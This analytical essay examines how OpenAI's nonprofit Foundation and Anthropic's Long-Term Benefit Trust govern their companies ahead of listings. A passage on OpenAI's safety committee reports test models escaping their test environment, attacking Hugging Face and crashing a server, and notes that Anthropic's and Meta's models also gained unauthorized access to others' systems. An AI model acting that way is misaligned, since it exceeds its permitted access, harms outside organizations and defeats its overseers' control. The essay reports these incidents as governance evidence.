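The dismissal itself was less radical, because choosing and replacing the chief executive is a basic task of any board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify about nonprofit governance, said that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. The directors' willingness to sacrifice the company was unusual, but the investors had accepted that risk when they signed. However, nobody has pointed to a danger in November 2023 that would have justified sacrificing it.

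If the guardians overreached, investors in a listed developer should take similar warnings in its prospectus literally. They might reasonably demand a lower price or a way to remove the guardians. They could also respond faster than Microsoft did. If OpenAI had been listed, its shares would have traded on the Monday the letter appeared, and shareholders' lawyers would probably have joined the board's opponents within days.

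*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the outcome to employees and Microsoft overpowering the guardians, which is a better explanation. It implies that a founder's voting majority at a listed company would be little help in a similar fight. Going public might ease the pressure somewhat, because employees could sell their shares instead of fighting to reverse a decision, and cash from an IPO would make the company less dependent on one partner.

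Safety may not have been the main issue. The board's public statement was about candor, and so was most of the later testimony. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The summary was short, and two of the new directors had hired the firm. Zilis complained in court that the summary had not disclosed what really happened.

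If the 2023 dispute was about candor, it is a weaker test of whether a mission can survive investors, since ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives they no longer trust. It would also suggest that a listing might help, because audited accounts and an independent audit committee give directors information that does not come only from the chief executive. Neither covers safety tests, however, and candor and safety are hard to separate at an AI developer. Directors who learn about a product from Twitter cannot judge beforehand whether it is safe to release. Even if they do not think any particular model is dangerous, they can conclude that they would not find out if one were.

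The testimony suggests that the board most likely acted because it distrusted its chief executive, and lost because OpenAI depended on its staff and Microsoft. Neither the distrust nor the dependence required a stock market listing. OpenAI's investors had tolerated the nonprofit's control for more than four years, but the board had never before used it in a way that threatened them so directly. Private ownership let Microsoft negotiate terms with OpenAI, but those terms gave it no say over the choice of chief executive. When Microsoft wanted to influence that choice, it relied on its ability to hire OpenAI's staff.

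### A different board with the same powers

The nonprofit kept its legal control after the crisis and through the 2025 restructuring, but the people exercising it changed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded the team researching how to control extremely powerful AI. It then disbanded Campbell's team, which studied the risks of AGI, and she left at the end of the year.

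Fried and Reiter count the departures of Sutskever and Murati as part of the damage the guardians may have caused. That is possible, but Sutskever said under oath that he left because he had "a big new vision" that was better suited to a new company.

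## OpenAI since 2025: foundation control and the prospect of a listing

Less than a year after Altman's return, OpenAI set out to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It removed the cap on investors' returns but had to keep the nonprofit in charge because two state attorneys general, who oversee charities in the US, objected. If OpenAI lists on its present terms, the nonprofit will still be responsible for protecting its mission.

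### The plan to end nonprofit control

News of the plan broke in September 2024. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Altman intended to take control away from the nonprofit's board and to receive equity worth billions. That December, OpenAI argued publicly that it "must" restructure to raise the capital it needed. It wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (quoted in Fried and Reiter). The for-profit would become a PBC and run its own affairs, while the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

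SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, supplied some of the pressure. Fried and Reiter report that it made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped-profit company with a corporation that had no cap. This condition concerned how much investors could earn, so OpenAI could meet it, and eventually did, without changing the nonprofit's power over the board. But the cap was also part of the mission, because all returns above it belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI gave up the cap partly to satisfy a private investor, well before any listing.

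### Two attorneys general object

Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, opened a review on 9 October 2024. Under state law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets there.

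In May 2025 OpenAI gave way and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It told employees that it had done so after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It may have had another reason too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, cites a *Financial Times* report from that February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against a takeover bid from Musk. A nonprofit that appoints the whole board is useful to managers as well as to the mission, if it is friendly to those managers.

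Keeping the nonprofit in control did not by itself put the mission first. In a letter that May, Not For Private Gain warned that directors of a Delaware PBC have no primary duty to a charitable mission unless the company's charter gives them one. OpenAI (2025) assured Bonta in its own letter that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". The attorneys general negotiated for five more months and in late October agreed not to object to the restructuring, in return for 20 concessions by Not For Private Gain's count.

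The table, based mostly on that group's comparison, shows what OpenAI had, what it asked for and what it got.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the business through its board | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints all directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | On safety and security |
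| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all returns above the cap | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |

The fourth row shows a real loss for the guardian. Microsoft's license used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have declined to sell AGI at all. Not For Private Gain regretted the change but recognized that the power to withhold AGI would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes for an IPO.

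### What OpenAI agreed to

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares in OpenAI Group PBC. As long as it holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or issue most new shares that vote on directors. These terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. Because Class N is separate from the Foundation's ordinary shares, the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board, as Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

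On most questions, the company's directors balance three interests, as the directors of any Delaware PBC do. But the charter says that on safety and security issues they "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. It also protects them from liability for following this rule.

In the earlier example of a finished model with a serious safety problem, an ordinary PBC's board could weigh the $5 billion of postponed revenue against the danger. OpenAI's directors cannot count the $5 billion as a benefit to shareholders, but they could still argue that OpenAI needs the money to pursue its mission, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor get ahead. The charter doesn't rule out such arguments, so directors can still take commercial considerations into account as means to the mission.

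Those arguments are slightly easier to make under OpenAI's current wording of its mission. Fried and Reiter summarize the 2019 structure as requiring the nonprofit to ensure that safe AGI was developed and benefited all of humanity. The 2025 mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the company's charter adds only that it "may also" support efforts to develop the technology safely. A director who sincerely believed that humanity would gain from getting AGI sooner could therefore vote for a risky release without mentioning profit.

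Fried told Gioino that dropping "safely" was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. The attorneys general also treated the mission as unchanged. California's agreement preserves the wording already in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the edit seems to have affected OpenAI's mission statement more than its legal purpose. The rule that directors consider only the mission matters more than the missing word, but its scope is unclear because neither the charter nor OpenAI has publicly defined "safety and security".

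The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power. It can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

OpenAI also agreed to keep following the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise could cost shareholders far more than delaying any model would. But the promise isn't in the certificate, so Not For Private Gain argues that it does not legally bind the company.

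### Nearly the same people on both boards

The Foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring, says Christiano's appointment did "the bare minimum". But California's agreement called for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board. Delaware asked only for two directors who did not serve on both boards, which Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies.

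OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance". The overlap makes a public fight between the two boards unlikely. But the Foundation's main power is to dismiss the company's directors, and most of the Foundation's board members are company directors themselves. If dismissal requires a simple majority of the Foundation's board, Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes, all from colleagues who sit on the company's board.

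A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides whether a relationship is disqualifying. Altman is the only employee on the board, but Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that other directors have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat through the 2023 crisis, owned part of Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

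These requirements would matter more after a listing. The Class N shares carry a majority of the votes for directors, so OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company and be exempt from the exchange's rule that most directors be independent. The agreements with the attorneys general would still require an independent majority.

The Foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's shares at close to $200 billion. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion, twenty times the $1 billion minimum it planned to spend in its first year of large-scale giving. Like the charities that control Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the Foundation needs its company to prosper. That should reassure investors and worry people who want the Foundation to act as a safety guardian.

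The warrant could add to that incentive. It gives the Foundation extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. The Foundation's original stake of about $130 billion valued the company at $500 billion, so OpenAI would have to be worth more than around $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. Not For Private Gain fears that this could bias the safety committee toward speed. But OpenAI says that the number of extra shares depends on the price when the warrant expires, after 15 years. A disaster might lower that price a great deal, while a six-month delay would make little difference unless OpenAI lost its place among the leading developers as a result.

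### What removing a director would take

Investors do have one way to remove a director. Fried and Reiter describe a charter clause under which holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If every ordinary share carries one vote, the calculation is:

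- The votes outside the Foundation come to 27 + 47 = 74% of the total.
- Two-thirds of 74 is 49.3, so a removal needs that many percentage points.
- Everyone except Microsoft has only 47, so no removal can succeed without Microsoft.
- With Microsoft's 27, the others must supply 22.3 of their 47 points, or just under half.

Not For Private Gain instead describes the clause as requiring a two-thirds vote of all shareholders, so the Foundation's shares help protect its directors. On that reading, if the Foundation voted against them, investors with 74% of the vote would need 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds.

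Today's stakes are less certain because OpenAI has sold more shares since then. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion in June 2026. A stake worth nearly $200 billion would be about 23% of that, although Bracy still put it at 26% in July. If the new shares diluted everyone equally, Microsoft would hold about 24% and the other shareholders 53%. A removal would then need the votes of 51.3% of all shares, which the other shareholders could only just reach without Microsoft, if holders of 97% of their shares agreed.

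A listing would make removal harder still, because shares whose owners don't vote count toward the threshold too, and small shareholders often don't bother.

Even if investors succeeded, they could remove only three directors in a year from a board of nine, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Fried and Reiter conclude that the removal power has "little bite". Not For Private Gain treats it as a greater threat, because investors could use it to single out directors who care too much about the mission. They could, but a Foundation that wanted such directors could appoint more of them. The power would be most useful against a Foundation that was already wavering, since losing a vote by two to one would embarrass its board.

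### The safety committee at work

When the attorneys general approved the restructuring, a critic named Weissman said the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 was some evidence, even though it failed. Better evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the safety committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more data had delayed a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

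The committee's delays are the clearest known case of an AI developer's guardian successfully using its power over a product. The committee acted quietly while OpenAI was privately owned, so the company did not have to explain a missed target to the stock market. But Kolter's account omits most of the details needed to judge the case. Outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether it did so before or after the restructuring. A week's delay to finish a test would do OpenAI little harm, and it would be weak evidence of what would happen if the committee wanted six months.

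The committee's record looks worse after an incident that began before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It did not realize that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

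The committee's power to veto releases did not help in this case. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have demanded tighter controls on testing, but only if someone had told it what was happening. OpenAI has not said whether anyone did, though it has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, so a different corporate structure might not have prevented the attack.

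The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If most of the directors see it that way, the committee has much less power in practice than in law. A committee in this position will mostly learn about dangers that the company chooses to report.

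### Who can enforce the mission

On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk in his lawsuit over OpenAI's alleged abandonment of its mission, Gioino reported. Three weeks later OpenAI sent the SEC its confidential draft. The verdict removed one large uncertainty for future shareholders and left enforcement of the mission mainly to the attorneys general, whose powers come from charity law and their own agreements with OpenAI.

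Only stockholders can sue to enforce an ordinary PBC's mission, but public officials can also act to protect OpenAI's. They can intervene if the Foundation keeps directors who undermine the mission, or if its safety committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. If OpenAI breaks its agreement with California, the dispute goes to a court in San Francisco.

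California confirmed in 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, and the Delaware Department of Justice served the company with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face attack (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Neither investigation has produced a public result. A group of 42 state attorneys general began a separate investigation in June (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*), but it concerns user safety, data practices and child protection, which could prompt a similar investigation of any AI company.

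State enforcement has its own weaknesses. Attorneys general have many other cases and depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them. They may also have goals unrelated to the mission, as Pennsylvania's did when he blocked the sale of Hershey to protect a town. The first commitment in California's agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. A future attorney general might be tempted to loosen the terms if OpenAI offered to build more in California in exchange.

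### Going public with a charity in control

*OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as its banks for the offering. Bracy writes that OpenAI's foundation would be the first American charity to take a company it controls public. She and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, which has sent the SEC a letter asking it to make OpenAI fully disclose the risks of this arrangement. The coalition wants to protect OpenAI's mission, but its letter appeals to investors' interests because the SEC's job is to protect investors.

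As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's charter since the restructuring. It asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive an IPO. The confidential draft might already contain changes.

Fried predicts that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if those terms get in the way of a good price. Under them, the Foundation would have to approve any change to the company's mission in writing, and give California 21 days' notice before consenting. OpenAI therefore cannot drop its mission by a shareholder vote alone, as Allbirds did with its environmental purpose. Ending the agreement requires the signatures of both OpenAI and the attorney general. A promise in an ordinary company's charter has no comparable protection, and Fried and Reiter themselves say that OpenAI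 cannot easily discard its guardians.

The protection is weaker if the Foundation wants to give up its power. Under California's agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to relinquish the Class N shares, and most of its members also run the company that is trying to list. Relinquishing the shares would probably count as a change of control, for which the agreement requires notice to the attorney general but not approval. An attorney general who objected would have three weeks to prepare a case and would have to argue that the directors were breaching their duty to the mission.

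The directors would have a respectable case for giving up control. If investors would pay 10% more for a company without nonprofit control, giving it up would add about $20 billion to the Foundation's stake, which the Foundation could spend on curing diseases. Jennings negotiated for the nonprofit both to keep control and to get a fair financial deal, but in this case the two aims would conflict. The 2025 negotiations suggest how such a case might end, since the attorneys general insisted on control over the board and on safety but let OpenAI remove the profit cap and the nonprofit's claim to govern AGI.

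Fried is therefore probably right that OpenAI could get some of the terms changed, especially those outsiders barely notice, such as the contract behind the safety committee's veto. He told Gioino that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". But in 2025 Altman did not manage to end the nonprofit's control, even with SoftBank's money at stake. An attorney general who gave up that control would now have to defend the decision while the state was still investigating how OpenAI's models came to attack another company.

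## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust under private ownership

Anthropic's leaders and their lawyers designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to guard the company's mission. No attorney general had a say in the design, because Anthropic was never a charity. The leaders also gave shareholders a way to abolish the Trust without the trustees' consent. Between September 2023, when Anthropic announced the Trust, and October 2026, when the company filed to go public, the trustees gained the right to choose most of the board. There is no public sign that they used that right to overrule the company's executives.

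### A purpose that includes profit

When it introduced the Trust, Anthropic justified it with an economic argument. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but the general public can't, and Anthropic thought AI might affect the public on an unprecedented scale. PBC status allowed Anthropic's directors to consider these effects, but they still depended on shareholders for their seats, whereas directors elected by the Trust would not.

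Anthropic wanted the trustees for extreme events and did not expect them to interfere in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed above everything else.

Anthropic created the Trust's special shares in a 2023 funding round and, in return, created a board seat for investors in that round and later ones. Private investors can make this kind of trade, unlike buyers on the Nasdaq.

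The trustees' legal purpose is the same as the company's. According to the Trust's lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, trustees must ensure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Fried and Reiter point out that trustees therefore never have to ignore investors and could put them first every time. OpenAI's directors do not have this freedom on safety questions. In the earlier example of a finished model with a serious safety problem, an Anthropic trustee could favor either a six-month delay or an immediate release and describe the choice as balancing these interests.

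No public official oversees the trustees either. The Trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve an aim instead of benefiting particular people, but it is not a charitable one. Attorneys general police the trustees of charities, as Pennsylvania's did at Hershey, while the company and some long-standing stockholders police Anthropic's. One early critic of the Trust worried that this would let shareholders sabotage it. He later wrote that an outsider had told him such clauses were normal in Delaware and mattered only if trustees broke the Trust's rules. That makes sabotage less of a worry, but nobody can act for the public if the trustees are merely timid.

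### The people on the Trust

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research organization;
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity;
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair;
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI systems do what people intend;
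- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of the charity Effective Ventures US.

Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, though they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Anthropic has emphasized that the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the Trust had replaced neither by June 2024. By January 2026 it had three members, and only Shah remained from the original five. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. In October the Trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fourth member was Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and one seat was still vacant.

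That seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company to get the job. But a trustee who might want a senior post at Anthropic has a personal interest that a ban on owning shares doesn't remove. Requiring trustees to wait a couple of years before working for the company would deal with most of the problem.

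Mowshowitz thinks the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership in October 2026 supports this view. Bernanke has handled a financial crisis and Stubbs has spent a career weighing difficult evidence, so they may be good judges of whether executives are being honest with them. But none of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research, as Christiano had, so they would probably have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a test result was alarming.

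The trustees have a contractual right to ask for information and resources. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. OpenAI's directors seem to have had weaker protection in 2022, when one of them learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Trustees also receive reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. However, all four have positions elsewhere, which may limit the time they have to read the reports and think of difficult questions.

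### From one director to four

The Trust began with the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It would gain a second seat in May 2026 and a third in May 2027, or sooner if the company raised enough money. Anthropic passed the funding milestones of $5 billion and $6 billion years early, so the Trust could elect two directors from July 2024 and three from that November, according to Stein-Perlman (2024) in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Tying the Trust's power to fundraising was sensible because pressure from investors was likely to grow as the company raised more money.

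The trustees were slow to use their new rights. They could have elected their first director in 2023, but Anthropic announced the choice of Jay Kreps, a software executive, only in May 2024. The board later grew to seven seats, four of them the Trust's. By April 2026 directors sat in all four, so the Trust's appointees had become a majority by then, up to 17 months after the trustees first had the right to choose one. (Taking a few months to find a good director is normal, but 17 months is a long time in this industry.)

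The exact date is hard to establish, partly because outsiders disagree about which directors the Trust elected. Fried and Reiter count Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, among the Trust's four, along with Kreps, Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) says in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that ordinary shareholders elected her and her brother Dario, and infers that the Trust elected Chris Liddell instead. If Fried and Reiter are right, one of the four directors the Trust chose to oversee management was helping to run the company.

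The Trust lost its majority when Kreps resigned in May 2026. By 7 October, less than three weeks before the public filing, the trustees had not replaced him. On either count, the Trust had three of the six serving directors, although it was entitled to a majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had an extra vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could settle most disagreements himself. He couldn't have cast the extra vote on his own dismissal, but a motion to dismiss him would have failed anyway on a vote of three to three.

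### What the Trust's directors could do

Even a board majority chosen by the Trust could not decide every matter alone. Between 2023 and 2025, as the Trust approached that majority, Anthropic added the charter provision that some matters could require approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board. A separate rule, which Stein-Perlman found in the charter, required 75% of the board to approve changes to the Trust's rights. The table gives these percentages as numbers of votes, assuming that both rules count only serving directors.

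| Directors serving | Elected by the Trust | Votes needed for 61% | Votes needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

In every row, the Trust's directors are one vote short of 61%. Three out of five is exactly 60%, so Anthropic's lawyers probably chose 61% deliberately.

How much this weakened the Trust depends on which decisions the rule covered, and those were listed in a private agreement with investors. If they included dismissing the chief executive, the Trust's directors could not have done so without persuading someone the Trust had not chosen. If they included only things like issuing new shares, the rule had little effect on the mission. The rule restricted only what the board could approve, so four of the seven directors could still refuse to approve a release that came before them, and such refusals are a large part of overseeing safety.

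By September 2026 Anthropic had dropped the 61% rule from its charter. According to loops, the investors' director probably kept some powers under the private agreement.

The 75% rule favored the Trust. On a seven-member board, the other three directors would have needed the votes of three of the Trust's four directors to change the Trust's rights in the charter.

The trustees themselves had little power beyond electing and removing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Fried and Reiter found a weaker right, to five days' notice of certain major transactions, though they are inconsistent about whether the Trust could also veto a change to the company's public benefit. Both descriptions can be correct if the directors elected by the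 Trust do the blocking. Five days is enough time for a board to meet and vote, but not for the trustees to replace directors who won't listen, unless they have candidates waiting. In October, they had left one seat empty for more than four months.

The charter implied that the Trust was also a party to a "Voting Agreement", which might have limited whom the trustees could elect. The agreement may have been innocuous, but Anthropic had not published it either, so outsiders could not check.

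### The vote that could end the Trust

Anthropic and its lawyers disclosed the termination power in 2023 without saying how large a majority it required, and Fried and Reiter still treated the figure as secret in May 2026. But anyone could buy a copy of the charter from the state of Delaware, and Stein-Perlman did so in June 2024. He found that stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's rights in the charter in two ways.

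One was a vote by 75% of the company's general voting power, rising to 85% in November 2025. The other was a vote by separate groups, which required a simple majority of each group until the same date. From then on, it required 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the shares from Anthropic's first major funding round (the Series A), and 75% of the other voting preferred stock, which later investors held.

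But the charter also required the consent of 75% of the board, which does not sound like a failsafe that works without the trustees. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic had been describing a different procedure, in the unpublished Trust Agreement. Two years later, loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let shareholders override the Trust, and reached a similar conclusion. The lawyers had written that all the governing documents used the same amendment procedures, so the 85% figure probably applied to the Trust Agreement too. Anthropic could have settled the matter at any time by publishing the agreement.

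Anthropic's seven founders may together have had enough votes to block a change that needed 85% approval. In February 2026 investors valued the company at $380 billion, and Fried and Reiter cite an estimate that each founder owned about $7 billion of it. That is 1.8% each, or 12.9% for all seven. Blocking the change would take more than 15% of the votes, so the founders would fall just short if every share carried a vote. But many shares did not. Amazon and Google, for example, had invested billions without getting voting shares. If voting shares made up less than 86% of the company, the founders' 12.9% of all shares came to more than 15% of the votes.

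The founders' position was even stronger under the other procedure. If their stakes were equal, five of the seven had 71% of the founders' stock and six had 86%, so six had to agree and any two could block the change. Half the Series A shares also had to support it, and early investors such as Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has spent years funding work on AI risk, were unlikely to vote against the Trust just to get a model out sooner.

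Fried and Reiter mention the founders' stakes only in a footnote, as something that might make the termination power harder or impossible for other investors to use. Those stakes deserve more attention because they affect which disputes the power could settle. If the trustees' directors had delayed a model with the founders' support, investors who lost money would probably have had no way to end the Trust. But if the trustees had tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, the other founders might well have sided with him, and most investors would have been happy to join them. The Trust was therefore most vulnerable when it opposed the founders, even though it existed partly to do so when necessary.

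This doesn't mean that the founders could have ended the Trust whenever they liked. They still needed the later investors and, for a change to the charter, some of the Trust's own directors. The trustees could also have moved faster. They could apparently remove their directors at any time and without giving a reason, while gathering the votes of 85% of a large private company would take weeks. But OpenAI's board also moved first in 2023. (The October filing replaced these terms with new ones and created new share classes, including one for the founders.)

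### Powerless or unproven

Stein-Perlman made the best-known criticism of the Trust before he saw the charter. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he argued that Anthropic had given the public no evidence that the trustees could act against stockholders' wishes. The company cited the Trust as evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit, but withheld the terms needed to check this.

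The charter partly reassured him. He found no major problems in it, and after trying to work out who owned which shares, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". He still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least let an independent reader review it and report any serious concerns.

The lawyers reply to this kind of criticism that nobody had built such a thing before. They called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment", and Anthropic wrote that it was rare to get something like this right on the first try. If the trustees had turned out to be foolish or had misunderstood their role, a Trust that nobody could amend would have been a disaster for the mission as well as the investors. This is a good argument for allowing amendments, but it doesn't justify keeping the terms secret, since an experiment is more useful when other people can see how it works.

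Fried and Reiter go further and argue that the termination power makes the arrangement workable, because it deters trustees from provoking investors. If the arithmetic above is right, though, investors couldn't remove the Trust without the founders' support, so the power reassured them less than Fried and Reiter suppose. Investors still put $30 billion into Anthropic in February 2026. Perhaps they trusted the founders to be sensible, or never expected the trustees to do anything drastic.

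By 2026, the trust was better described as "unproven" than "powerless." Its trustees could elect and remove four of seven directors, which gave them real legal power even if some matters needed a fifth vote, but they had never publicly used that power against the wishes of the people running the company.

### The safety policy, February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases a model's safeguards on how dangerous the model is. The February 2026 revision let the company keep developing a possibly dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

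There is a reasonable case for the change. If a rival is already selling a model that can help someone build a weapon, Anthropic does little good by pausing alone, and it may lose the money and influence it needs to make other models safer. But under the new rule, whether Anthropic pauses depends on what the least careful developer does. If every developer adopted the rule, one reckless release would free all the others to continue. The old rule could have kept one company's most capable models off the market while the rest caught up on safeguards.

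Anthropic's procedures called for the board to consult the trustees before approving changes to the policy, so the Trust should have had a part in this decision. The trustees' advice is not public. They may have found the case for the change persuasive, or objected but not pressed the matter. There is no sign that they removed a director over the change or criticized it publicly. For anyone who thinks the revision was a mistake, this lack of visible response is the strongest evidence that the Trust did too little while Anthropic was private.

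### The Pentagon dispute

In the same week, Anthropic's executives refused to let the Pentagon use the company's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, responded by sanctioning the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Anthropic challenged the sanctions in court.

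The direct cost was modest. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone at $16.8 billion. The sanctions were more dangerous than the loss of the contract because they might have forced other military contractors to stop using Claude too. It is hard to estimate how many customers stayed away, but the dispute did not deter private investors, whose valuation of Anthropic rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May.

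Refusing the Pentagon's terms was a sacrifice for a principle, or at least a gamble. Google faced a similar choice and eventually dropped its own list of forbidden uses. But Anthropic's executives led the refusal, and no public evidence shows that the trustees took part. The refusal is therefore good evidence about the founders' values in 2026 but very weak evidence about the Trust. If a later chief executive wanted to accept the terms, the trustees would have to decide whether to stop them, and nobody knows what they would do.

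### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's closest case to the delayed model in the earlier example was Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In April 2026, the company gave it to a limited group of organizations that could use it to repair their own systems, instead of selling it to everyone. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei later said that Anthropic had held the model back for four months. He used the decision to defend the company's strategy of competing at the frontier while trying to raise the industry's standards.

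The delay must have cost some revenue, but Anthropic was still private and had no public quarterly targets to meet. It also raised money at the $965 billion valuation the month after it announced the restricted release. Investors may have admired its caution. They may also have reasoned that a model too dangerous to sell would be very valuable, in which case holding it back helped promote it.

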